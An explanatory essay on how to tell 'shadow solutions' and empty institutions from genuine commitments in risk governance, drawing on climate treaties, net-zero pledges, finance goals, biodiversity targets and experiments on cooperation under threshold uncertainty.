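# Indicators for telling shadow solutions from genuine commitments in risk governance

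## What is a shadow solution, and what would a genuine commitment be?

Risk governance is the work of keeping large dangers in check, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. The instruments that governments and companies use for this include treaties, laws, declarations, codes of conduct and company policies. Some instruments change what their makers do about the danger. Others are presented as solutions but leave their makers' conduct roughly as it was, or change it mainly in ways that suit the makers.

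In *We Never Had Paris*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2026) defines shadow solutions as proposals for climate action that "do not respond to the real problem" and instead serve the much more limited concerns of people with power over policy. In his typical case, political leaders accept a deal that protects vested interests, the status quo and their own constituencies, then present it to the public as a great victory for humanity and future generations. Gardiner writes about climate, but he finds the same structure in nuclear proliferation, nuclear waste and intensive agriculture, and nothing in the definition is specific to greenhouse gases.

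### Why each generation passes costs on

Gardiner's explanation begins with what he calls a perfect moral storm, a convergence of several obstacles to ethical conduct. *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006), the original version, describes three. First, the causes and effects of climate change are spread across the globe, and there is no world government to coordinate a response. Second, they are spread across time. Third, moral theories deal poorly with the distant future, scientific uncertainty and what we owe nature. The spread across time matters most for shadow solutions. People who burn fossil fuel get the energy now, while 15 to 40 percent of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

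Gardiner isolates the temptation in a simple model. Generations follow one another without overlapping, and each cares only about its own period and can affect only later generations. Each can take up an activity that benefits it modestly but severely harms every later generation. As an invented example, suppose the benefit is 1 and the harm to each later generation is 5. If every generation takes up the activity, the first gains 1, the second gains 1 and loses 5, and the fourth gains 1 and loses 15, because three earlier generations have each harmed it. Every generation after the first would do better if all of them abstained, but each is 1 better off going ahead, whatever the others do.

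This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which each party does better by cheating, though all would do better by cooperating. People who share a fishery can often escape the dilemma because they can agree on penalties or will need one another's goodwill next year. Neither solution is available in Gardiner's version, since the fourth generation cannot punish the first and has nothing to offer it. The first generation also gains nothing from a general agreement to abstain, so it has no reason to start the chain of cooperation.

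The assumptions are severe, since real generations overlap and most parents care what happens to their children. Gardiner grants that overlap complicates the picture but thinks the basic problem remains. Concern for descendants may not be enough to solve it either. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models generations that care about those who follow, and concludes that extinction risk itself makes people discount the future more heavily. Long-term investments then look less attractive, so the incentive to prevent extinction weakens as the danger grows. The paper offers this as one reason for underinvestment in protection against climate change, pandemics and the possible risks of transformative AI. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how strongly real governments behave this way.

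Gardiner says the pattern can appear over various timescales and inside governments, corporations and families, so a "generation" does not have to last thirty years. For example, a cabinet with two years left in office can act as the first generation.

### Three versions of the same problem

The same danger can pose different problems for leaders depending on whom they set out to protect, and Gardiner distinguishes three versions. In the stewardship version, each country's leaders protect all of its citizens, indefinitely into the future. In the generational version, they protect only current citizens, perhaps just the older and more powerful ones, and count only the benefits and burdens that arrive within those people's lifetimes. In the elite version, political and economic leaders pursue their own interests over the next few elections or business cycles. Leaders produce a shadow solution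 when they claim to be working on the stewardship version but actually solve one of the two narrower ones.

Suppose the large emitters sign a climate agreement that suits people now over fifty. Gardiner expects a policy with that bias to favor solar geoengineering (reflecting some sunlight back into space), forty-year adaptation plans and military spending, and to do much less to cut emissions. Such an agreement could achieve its aims, with governments funding it in full and complying with every clause, and the sea walls holding for as long as any signatory lives. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide would accumulate, and the sea, which the IPCC expects to keep rising for centuries to millennia, would eventually top the walls. The signatories would have solved the generational version of the problem but barely addressed the stewardship version. They would probably have made the stewardship version harder,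 because their successors would inherit more carbon dioxide and more power stations and factories that run on fossil fuel.

Money, activity and even perfect compliance therefore do not show that a commitment is genuine. Gardiner expects shadow solutions to become more active over time. Early ones mostly involved waiting to see what happened. In 2011 he sketched a deliberately crude model of how successive generations of the rich and powerful would act in twenty-year periods. In the model, action is very weak from 1990 to 2009 and better but still modest from 2010 to 2029. From 2030 to 2049 emissions cuts improve again, but the main effort goes into adaptation, military spending and geoengineering research. In each period leaders can truthfully say that they are doing more than their predecessors did. Improvement on past efforts is therefore a poor test of whether an agreement is adequate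 to the problem, though its defenders may fairly ask what evidence would ever show that it is not a shadow solution.

### Institutions without powers

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, developed a related concept, the "empty institution", which is a body or agreement whose mandate excludes making or implementing policy. He has followed UN environmental negotiations in person since 1999, and he bases the concept on 21 negotiating rounds and 44 interviews. His three cases are the UN Forum on Forests, the UN Commission on Sustainable Development and the Copenhagen Accord on climate change.

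States created the Forum on Forests in 2000, after years of talks had failed to produce a forest treaty. They can discuss forests there, but the Forum has no power to bind anyone. In *Hostage to Norms*, an earlier study of forest politics, Dimitrov (2005) explained such institutions by a norm that states should act jointly on environmental problems. The norm makes it hard for governments to abandon a failed initiative, so they set up a hollow institution and keep meeting. Sometimes, he argued, they go further and design "decoy" institutions whose function is to preempt governance. The Commission on Sustainable Development was similar. States founded it after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio to follow up on what the summit had agreed, and it could review and recommend but not compel.

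The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 is the grandest of the three cases. Dimitrov remembers 119 kings, presidents and prime ministers attending, but they produced a short, hastily assembled text based on voluntary national pledges. In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he said he thinks such results do harm as well as no good, because governments can point to the institution and say that they have already established something and need nothing else. This reduces the pressure for a real policy and gives inaction some official legitimacy.

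Dimitrov identifies empty institutions by the powers their founders deliberately withhold, while Gardiner identifies shadow solutions by whose concerns they serve. An analyst can therefore find an empty institution by reading its mandate, but finding a shadow solution requires a view of what an adequate response would look like, which people will dispute. However, a search for missing powers would miss the sea-wall agreement described above, which has all the powers it needs and uses them for the wrong people. The label "empty institution" also fits some of Dimitrov's own cases better than others. The Copenhagen Accord recognized the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and set a target of $100 billion a year in climate finance for poorer countries by 2020, which donors reached in 2022. Gardiner criticizes that money, much of which came as loans or relabeled aid. The Accord is still an awkward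 example of an empty institution, because it led to funding on that scale, even if the money came late and in poor form.

### What else could it be?

A disappointing instrument may be a shadow solution, an empty institution, a sincere effort that failed, or a modest measure that was described honestly. People often confuse these, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows how easily this happens. Under it, developed countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012.

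Kyoto set binding national targets, but Gardiner judged it a shadow solution, at best a prudent wait-and-see policy for part of the current generation and at worst a sham that created a comfortable illusion of progress. A defender could call it a sincere effort that failed. The United States, then the largest emitter, withdrew in 2001, and the remaining countries saved the deal at Bonn and Marrakesh only by making concessions to Russia and Japan. Some of Kyoto's supporters treated it as a modest measure from the start. Olivier Deleuze, Belgium's energy minister, said that he could point to at least ten shortcomings but preferred an imperfect living agreement to a perfect one that did not exist. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, said of the same deal that negotiators could now go home and "look our children in the eye".

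Deleuze and Wallström were talking about the same text. Whether a measure is described honestly therefore depends on what its drafters and promoters say about it, and they may disagree with one another. The description matters because ministers who present a small step as the answer give people an excuse to stop asking for more, which they would not have if everyone called the step small.

To tell a shadow solution from a sincere failure, one can ask whether the instrument would have dealt with the risk if everything had gone to plan. By this test, Gardiner has the stronger argument about Kyoto. The countries that took on cuts produced around 30 percent of global emissions, so cutting their emissions by 5 percent would have reduced the global total by only about 1.5 percent. Kyoto's defenders reply that it was only a first step. The international relations scholar Elizabeth DeSombre made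 that case in 2004 and called Gardiner's skepticism "unwarranted". At the time, nobody could know whether larger steps would follow.

A shadow solution doesn't require anyone to lie. Gardiner ended his 2006 paper by suggesting that a generation can exploit its position in time without admitting it to others or, perhaps more importantly, to itself. Climate change is complicated enough that people can focus on the considerations that excuse delay and overlook the rest. Twenty years later, he quotes Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change, who suspects that reform stalls partly because good-faith lawyers and negotiators still believe in incremental change.

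In *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, the philosopher Marion Hourdequin (2026) explains some of the psychology behind shadow solutions. She agrees that some people obscure inaction on purpose, but finds that others are morally ambivalent. They care about future people but also value the comfort and stability of present arrangements, and they do not know how to rank the two. This ambivalence can lead a lecturer to describe the climate crisis to students and then tell them that their generation can solve it. It can also lead an official to insist that people will never give up their cars.

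If Gardiner and Hourdequin are right, looking for dishonest negotiators will miss many shadow solutions, and a negotiator's evident sincerity does little to show that an agreement isn't one. It makes more sense to examine the agreement itself.

### Additionality and scale

A commitment is genuine if it makes whoever adopts it do more about a risk than they otherwise would, and if the scale of that action matches the risk.

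The first part is additionality, the difference between what a party does under a commitment and what it would have done without it. Additionality can be close to zero even when compliance is perfect. Gardiner points out that Germany and the United Kingdom had already cut emissions, or had cuts under way, in the early 1990s for other reasons. The EU was therefore likely to meet its Kyoto target, and it made its promise with this in mind. High compliance with other treaties doesn't prove additionality either. Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that states keep most of their environmental promises although they face almost no penalty for breaking them, and that scholars find this puzzling. One explanation is that states often promise what they already intended to do.

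Scale needs a second benchmark. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000) compares actual policy both with what would have happened under no agreement and with the best collective outcome. For emissions, the comparison reduces to a simple score:

E = (N − A) / (N − O)

N is the level of emissions with no agreement, A is the actual level and O is the collective optimum. The numerator is the additionality, and the denominator is the full reduction needed to reach the optimum. A score of 0 means the agreement had no effect on emissions, and a score of 1 means it brought them to the optimum. The paper applied its method to two treaties on air pollution that crosses European borders and found that both had positive effects but fell substantially short of the optimum. Many real instruments probably also score between the two extremes, and there is no obvious threshold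 above which a commitment counts as genuine.

The choice of O again raises Gardiner's question of whose problem the parties are solving. Suppose emissions would be 100 without a treaty and are 90 with it. If protecting all future citizens requires emissions of 40, the treaty scores 10/60, or about 0.17. If the optimum counts only the interests of people now over fifty, it might lie at 85, and the same treaty scores 10/15, or about 0.67. An analyst who adopts the signatories' own idea of the optimum can therefore give a shadow solution a high score. N is also hard to establish because nobody observes the world without the treaty, and a government can make its effort look larger by exaggerating how much it would have emitted.

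### Indicators and their errors

Scores of this kind also become available late, often decades after the signing. Legislators, investors and citizens have to decide how far to trust an instrument when it is adopted, so they need indicators. An indicator is a feature, observable at adoption or soon after, that is more common in shadow solutions than in genuine commitments.

An indicator is only more common in shadow solutions, so some genuine commitments will have it and some shadow solutions will lack it. Flagging a genuine commitment is a false alarm, and failing to flag a shadow solution is a miss. Suppose there are 50 shadow solutions and 50 genuine commitments, and 40 of the shadow solutions and 20 of the genuine commitments have a certain feature. Using that feature as an indicator flags 60 instruments, 20 of them false alarms, and misses 10 shadow solutions. Finding the feature in a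 new instrument of the same sort should raise the estimated probability that it is a shadow solution from 50 percent to about 67 percent, which is useful but far from proof. If 40 of the 50 genuine commitments also had the feature, it would not help tell the two kinds apart, however bad it looked.

Both errors do harm. After a miss, the public relaxes and governments gain the excuse that Dimitrov describes. The harm from a false alarm is easier to overlook. Hourdequin largely accepts Gardiner's account of climate politics but worries that the account could become self-fulfilling. Some of her students, persuaded that ethical appeals have failed, conclude that ethics has no place in climate policy and that only self-interest can move states. If critics condemn a sound agreement as a sham, they may weaken the support it needs to work.

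Five features come up again and again when critics accuse an instrument of being for show:

- Most of the burden falls late in the life of the commitment, often after its authors have left office (backloading).
- The targets are so vague that nobody could say what would count as missing them.
- No outsider checks whether the party kept its promise (verification), or nothing happens when it has broken it (enforcement).
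- The promise costs so little that an insincere party could make it as easily as a sincere one.
- Reviews take place on schedule, but their findings never change what any party must do.

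## Does it matter if the burdens fall mostly in the future?

Delaying most of the burdens is a reason to doubt a commitment, although a government that promises to act in twenty years may be entirely sincere. Those who make the promise are often not the ones who will bear the burdens, and a plan that is best today may no longer be best when the time comes to act.

Politicians who set a target for 2050 get the credit at once, while their successors have to close the power stations. The successors have no obligation to the people who made the promise, and voters may have elected them to break it. President Joe Biden, who took office in 2021, adopted a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning the United States would by then remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted. Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate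 treaty under which countries set their own pledges.

Delay shifts both the damage from climate change and the cost of preventing it into the future. Gardiner cites Thiery and colleagues (2021), who estimated how many extreme events people of different ages will live through. For people over 55 in 2020, the amount of future warming makes relatively little difference to that number. Children under 10 in that year face about a fourfold increase in extreme events even if warming stops at 1.5°C.

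A late deadline can also fail when the same people stay in charge and want the same things. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, now called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government would like to announce that it will never pay for flood defenses there, so that people stay away. But once houses are built, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

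Climate deadlines can fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that it will close all gas-fired power stations in twenty years. Closing them will then be worth 10 to the country. If companies believe the announcement, they build no new stations, and closing the old ones costs 6. If they doubt it, they keep building, and closure costs 14 because it means scrapping stations with decades of use left. A government that weighs costs and benefits on the day will therefore go ahead if companies believed the announcement and back down if enough of them doubted it.

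### Two paths to the same target

An end date is weak evidence of how much of the work will be done by the people who set it. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach zero in year 30. If emissions fall steadily from the start, it emits 1,500 units in total. It could keep the same promise by holding emissions at 100 for 20 years and then cutting them steadily to zero, but it would emit 2,000 units before the cuts began and 500 afterwards, or 2,500 in total.

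Rogelj (2023), a climate scientist at Imperial College London, cites the IPCC's conclusion that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions are the dominant factor in global warming. The extra 1,000 units in the example equal ten years of emissions at the starting rate. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that every five years at current emissions adds around 0.1°C, according to a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). For the world as a whole, ten extra years of emissions would therefore add roughly 0.2°C to peak warming.

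The difference between the two plans suggests a simple measure:

Burden share = cuts made during the authors' term of office / total cuts promised

The steady plan cuts emissions from 100 to about 83 during the five-year term of the policymakers who wrote it, so their burden share is 17 percent. Under the delayed plan, the burden share is zero. Five years is also 17 percent of the thirty-year schedule, so the steady plan places a proportional part of the burden within the term. Dividing the burden share by the term's share of the schedule gives a score of 1 for the steady plan and 0 for the delayed one. A score well below 1 indicates backloading.

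Tonnes are only a rough measure of cost, however. The first cuts are often the cheapest, so even a steady decline may leave later governments with most of the cost. An analyst should also count only the cuts that the commitment itself causes. This is a problem for near-term climate pledges. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to UNEP's latest report, observes that countries on track to meet theirs have typically set targets much weaker than what they would achieve on current trends.

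### How do net-zero pledges score?

Net-zero pledges are the most widespread backloaded promises in climate policy. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) counts 137 of 198 countries and territories with a net-zero target. It finds that target-setting has stalled and that the credibility of existing targets is the bigger concern.

The measure can give a rough score for the world as a whole. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), countries' current pledges would cut global emissions by 5–8 percent by 2030 and 11–15 percent by 2035, compared with 2025. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts the latest acceptable date for net-zero greenhouse gas emissions in the 2070s. Even if the world took until 2070, a straight line from 2025 would require cuts of 11 percent by 2030 and 22 percent by 2035. The pledges therefore score roughly 0.5 to 0.7, if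 governments keep them. UNEP's pathway for keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as still possible requires cuts of 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035.

Unlike a global score, separate ratings for each country can show which promises are credible. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues rated countries' targets this way in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, a 2023 paper in *Science*. They asked whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether existing policies would put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. Targets that did well on all three, such as the European Union's, were rated "higher confidence", and the others were rated "lower" or "much lower".

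About 90 percent of the targets fell into the two weaker groups. Only 12 of the 35 were legally binding, according to CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate*. The paper then projected how much the world would warm if governments kept different sets of promises:

| What governments deliver | Median warming this century |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C |
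| Current policies and higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| Current policies and higher- and lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| Current policies and all net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all pledges for the next decade | 1.7°C |

Net-zero targets would take 0.7°C off the warming expected from current policies, but 0.5°C of that depends on promises in the two weaker groups. These figures are very uncertain because warming under current policies alone could range from 1.7°C to 3.0°C, depending on what governments do after 2030.

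These ratings are judgments about the future, and a low one doesn't prove bad faith. Rogelj and colleagues themselves say that targets naturally come before implementation, and that a target that is certain to be met adds no ambition. Many of the pledges were only a few years old in 2023, so a low rating might have meant that a pledge was new rather than empty.

That defense has since weakened. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. It projects 2.7°C of warming on current policies, the same as in 2021–2024, and 1.9°C if governments carry out everything they have announced. UNEP's equivalent figures are 2.8°C and 2.1°C, partly because it reports the warming that the world has a 66 percent chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker uses 50 percent. Rogelj says UNEP's projections have worsened since last year, mainly because of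 policy rollbacks in the United States. Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* also mentions revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets alone adds 0.06–0.07°C, so one change of government undid a small but measurable part of the world's pledges.

Delay can also make the shortfall look smaller. UNEP now puts the 2035 gap between countries' pledges and the 1.5°C pathway at 16 billion tonnes. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the pathway in its 2025 report, which assumed that cuts began in 2020. Rogelj stresses that the smaller gap is not progress, because UNEP had to replace a pathway that had become impossible with one that allows more warming. The new pathway still requires faster cuts, averaging 5.7 percent a year instead of 5.0 percent. It also relies on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide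 from the air this century, and UNEP is unsure whether that is possible. Some of the burden is therefore now built into the pathway, so comparing pledges with the pathway will not reveal it.

In 2025, UNEP nevertheless cited progress on net-zero pledges as one of its reasons for denying that the Paris Agreement had failed. Gardiner replies in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* that these very long-term voluntary commitments are the kind most at risk of becoming shadow solutions, and that relying on them is "a triumph of hope over experience". The evidence so far mostly favors Gardiner on the pledges as a group. But it does not justify dismissing a pledge because its date is distant, since almost every net-zero pledge has a distant date, including the EU's. The EU's target stands out because of what the EU is doing in the meantime.

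### When is it reasonable to wait?

The climate scientist Tom Wigley and the economists Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made the best-known case for delay in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (1996). They compared different routes to the same eventual concentration of carbon dioxide and argued that it could be cheaper to start slowly and cut emissions harder later. Power stations and factories last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. Technology will probably improve, and money not spent on expensive cuts now can earn a return and pay for more cuts later. Waiting also gives governments time to learn how bad the problem is and which remedies work.

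Waiting has sometimes turned out well. Renewable Matter reports that solar panel uptake since the Paris Agreement has been seven times faster than expected. A country that waited to buy panels paid much less than the early buyers. But prices fell partly because the early buyers gave manufacturers customers and experience, so the advantage of waiting depends on others buying early.

The argument also justifies less delay than people sometimes claim. The country that emits 100 units a year might have equipment that lasts 40 years and is evenly spread in age. If it scraps nothing early but makes every replacement clean, emissions fall by 2.5 units a year and reach 50 in year 20. It can then cut the rest over the last decade, for a total of 1,750 units. That is more than the 1,500 units of the steady decline, but much closer to it than to the 2,500 of the delayed plan. Equipment turnover can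 therefore justify a slower start, but not twenty years at 100, which would require the country to keep replacing dirty equipment with more dirty equipment.

Wigley and his coauthors also held the climate goal fixed, whereas the delayed plan above lets total emissions grow. If the country has to stay within 1,500 units, it must reach zero a year earlier for every year it stays at 100. After ten years of waiting, it would have 500 units left and need to reach zero by year 20, cutting three times as fast as under the steady plan. A government that defends a slow start but keeps the same end date is allowing more total emissions, which changes the goal as well as the timing.

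Interim milestones help show that a slow-starting plan is a genuine commitment, provided the first is due while the people who wrote the plan are still in office and is specific enough that they could fail to meet it. If nothing is due before 2045, voters have no chance to judge those people on their results. The ozone treaty gave poorer countries a grace period, but with fixed dates.

Spending now is also good evidence of a genuine commitment. A government that says it is waiting for better technology should be paying for research, power grids and trial plants while it waits. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds warned against reading their results as a case for doing nothing, partly because new energy sources need sustained research and take many years to reach the market. Joeri Rogelj said of net zero in Bloomberg's *Most Nations Aiming For Net-Zero Emissions Fail To Meet Targets* (2023) that "the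 hard steps in the long run need to be planned for today".

Steps that are hard to reverse help most against time inconsistency, because they change what a future government will want to do. In the gas example, a ban on new stations today would keep the cost of closure at 6, so the government in office twenty years later would have good reason to go ahead with closure. Demolishing coal plants and signing long contracts for clean power have a similar effect. Laws are weaker because legislatures can amend them, as the EU did when it postponed some duties in its AI Act. But laws still help, and Rogelj and colleagues describe legally binding targets as a form of insurance against political turnover.

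### The Baku finance goal

Money promised to other countries can be backloaded too. At the UN climate talks in Baku in November 2024, governments agreed that developed countries would take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. They also called for the total from all public and private sources to reach at least $1.3 trillion a year by the same date. Gardiner notes that the meeting ended in anger and recriminations.

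The $300 billion goal has the same weakness as a bare promise to reach zero in year 30. Suppose donors start from the old goal of $100 billion a year. If they raise the amount in equal yearly steps from 2025 to 2035, developing countries receive $1,200 billion more over the period than they would have at the old level. If donors make the whole increase in 2035, developing countries receive $200 billion more. Donors meet the goal either way. Inflation makes waiting even cheaper because the goal is a fixed sum in dollars. If prices rise 3 percent a year, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what about $217 billion bought in 2024.

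For the years in between, governments said in the agreement that they would try to at least triple annual payments from the main UN climate funds by 2030, from 2022 levels, but those funds handle only a small part of climate finance. The $300 billion has no schedule of yearly amounts and no division among donors, and later parliaments can refuse to approve the money. The goal is therefore heavily backloaded and has few of the features that would make the delay look reasonable. It may still produce money, as the Copenhagen Accord's equally distant goal eventually did.

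## Do vague targets show a lack of commitment?

Governments at Baku did not divide the $300 billion among donors. If the world raises only $200 billion in 2035, no single country will have broken its promise, and each can blame the others.

Vague wording protects people who make promises in much the same way. If emissions fall by 12 percent by 2030, a minister who promised a 30 percent cut has failed, but one who promised to "strengthen climate action" can present the 12 percent, or even a new committee, as success. No outcome counts as breaking the vague promise, so critics have to argue about what it meant before they can argue about what the government did. At the White House in 2023, leading AI companies made a similar promise to "prioritize" research on the societal risks of their systems.

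### Obligation, precision and interpretation

Vagueness is only one way a promise can be weak. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three properties of a rule. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties give outsiders, such as a court, to interpret and apply it.

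How binding a commitment is, how precise it is and how much authority it gives to others can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties gave almost no authority to anyone else. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and human rights, is moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Europe's original competition rules were binding and mostly imprecise, but the European courts had the power to interpret them.

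Vagueness is most useful to a promiser when no court can interpret the promise. A judge can decide whether a driver took "due care", but in most international affairs the governments bound by a vague rule also interpret it. Abbott and colleagues think that governments usually choose vague wording deliberately. They cite the US State Department's manual, according to which very general undertakings with no criteria for performance frequently reflect an intent not to be legally bound.

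### A test for breach

A simple test of precision is to ask: could a named body, using named data on a named date, find this party in breach?

For example, a side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement required Canada, Mexico and the United States to "provide for high labor standards". This wording fails the test because it doesn't specify which standards matter, how high they must be or when anyone should check. A government could raise the minimum wage, let factory inspections lapse and claim to have complied.

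A version that passes might read: "By the end of 2030, fatal accidents at work will fall to 3 per 100,000 workers a year, as counted by the national statistics office under today's rules. The International Labour Organization will publish a finding on whether the country has met this figure by June 2031." If the rate stayed above 3, the government could not explain it away. But this precision narrows the promise to fatal accidents, leaving out wages, unions and child labor.

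The test can identify promises that nobody could break, but a promise that passes may still require no effort. A country that already has 2 deaths per 100,000 workers could sign this one and do nothing. Abbott and colleagues make the same point with drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 will not slow them down, but an instruction to "drive slowly" might, if they take it to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed.

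### How negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement

Governments began choosing ambiguous words for the Paris Agreement four years before they adopted it. At Durban in 2011, the European Union and many other parties wanted to negotiate a new treaty, while India wanted to leave room for something weaker. More than 36 hours past the deadline, delegates agreed that the result could be a protocol, another legal instrument or an "agreed outcome with legal force". According to *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016), the last phrase had no accepted meaning, so both sides could claim that it supported them.

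Later changes mostly weakened countries' obligations. Gardiner, drawing on Dimitrov's account of the talks, reports that national "commitments" became "contributions" and that negotiators deleted the word "fulfill". The EU wanted to require countries at least to "implement" their pledges, but the United States refused. Under the final text, each country must submit a new pledge every five years and report regularly on its progress. It does not have to achieve what it pledged, so a country that misses its pledge by half is not in breach.

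The most disputed change came on the last day. The supposedly final draft stated that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. In a treaty, "shall" generally creates a legal obligation, while "should" only makes a recommendation. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explains that the American delegation objected apparently because it believed a binding duty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or of majorities in both houses of Congress. President Barack Obama had no prospect of getting either. Secretary of State John Kerry said that the United States would not support the agreement unless the wording changed.

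The conference secretariat then read out "should" as part of a "technical correction", according to *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), a bulletin from the advocacy group Third World Network. The French hosts called the original word a typing error. In Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*, the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of Congo says "nobody's buying that". A spokesperson for a bloc that included China and India said the change diluted one of its "super-red" lines.

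The French explanation may well be true. Bodansky also treats "shall" as a mistake, and Kerry said that every earlier text had different wording. But even if "shall" was a slip, the Americans chose "should" deliberately. Two months earlier, the State Department had told the Senate that it was not seeking legally binding emissions targets.

However, the episode is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A president determined to cut emissions would have faced the same Senate and had the same reason to avoid it. Using "shall" also wouldn't have made the clause precise, because the clause set no minimum size for the targets. A country could have complied by promising a cut of 1 percent.

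The national pledges were often more precise, but they were hard to compare. In their first pledges, the EU measured its cuts from 1990, the United States from 2005 and Japan from 2013. A country that emitted 100 units in 1990, 120 in 2005 and 110 in 2013 could describe a target of 84 units as a cut of 16, 30 or 24 percent, depending on the baseline. The choice of year helps a government make a modest cut look bold, but anyone can still check whether the country meets the target.

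### Do clearer targets get more done?

The Aichi targets, 20 goals that governments adopted in 2010 under the UN's biodiversity treaty, allow a rough test. The same governments wrote all of them in one plan, but worded some much more clearly than others. In *Relating characteristics of global biodiversity targets to reported progress*, Green, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) divided the targets into 54 elements. Of the 441 experts they invited, 49 rated each element from 0 to 10 on features such as clarity and ambition. The researchers compared these scores with ratings of progress in two international assessments, the Global Biodiversity Outlook and a draft by IPBES, an intergovernmental science body.

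The table below gives their regression coefficients as odds ratios. A figure of 3 means that each extra point on a feature was associated with three times the odds of a better progress rating.

| Feature of the element | Global Biodiversity Outlook | IPBES draft |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Applicable at global, regional and national scales | 4.5* | 7.5 |
| Unambiguous | 3.0 | 3.5 |
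| Measurable | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Specific | 2.4* | 2.2* |
| Ambitious | 0.5* | 0.4* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Governments made more progress on elements that the experts found unambiguous and measurable. The link between progress and specificity was borderline significant. There was no significant link between progress and ambition, though the experts' ambition scores varied little.

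This does not show that clear wording caused the progress. Realism had by far the strongest association with progress, so governments may have written most clearly about the tasks they expected to be easy. Green and colleagues tested each feature separately, even though many of them occurred together. The experts also gave their scores in 2018, four years after the first progress assessment, and may have judged some elements realistic because those elements were already going well. The researchers call their results indicative, partly because most of the 49 experts came from one UN regional group of mainly Western countries.

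Clear wording may help even governments that are trying to meet a target. Under Target 11, countries could count protected areas and "other effective area-based conservation measures" toward the total, but the parties did not define the second category until 2018. Until then, a government that wanted to use such measures could not tell how much of its land and sea they already covered.

Target 11 also shows that a precise figure can leave out important parts of a goal. Countries were on track to protect the promised 17 percent of land by 2020, but they were unlikely to meet the vaguer parts of the target, which called for well-managed and well-connected areas in places that matter for biodiversity. Many protected areas lie in remote mountains that face little pressure. A government could therefore meet the precise figure while preventing very little harm that would otherwise have happened.

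### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Laboratory games give better evidence about cause and effect, although they test uncertainty about a danger, not vague wording in a promise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for a common pool at €0.10 each, and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05. But if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15, which represented a climate catastrophe. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

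Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The size of the loss was also uncertain in two of the four versions of the game.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 chips |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 chips |
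| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 chips |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 chips |

The incentives explain the collapse. If a group knows the threshold and needs one more chip, a player who pays €1 for it avoids a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range reduces the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth about €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 added, a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the whole group, which puts the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

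Later experiments suggest that even moderate uncertainty about a threshold undermines cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* narrowed the range. No group avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and 40 percent did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 percent of groups raised that much, compared with 30 percent when the threshold could be anything up to $240. When players learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132, 70 percent of groups reached $120, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement over 30 percent was not statistically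 significant.

A clear line can therefore help people cooperate, because everyone can see that their own shortfall might be decisive. The students who crossed the line lost money automatically, so treaty drafters can't create the same effect just by writing down a number.

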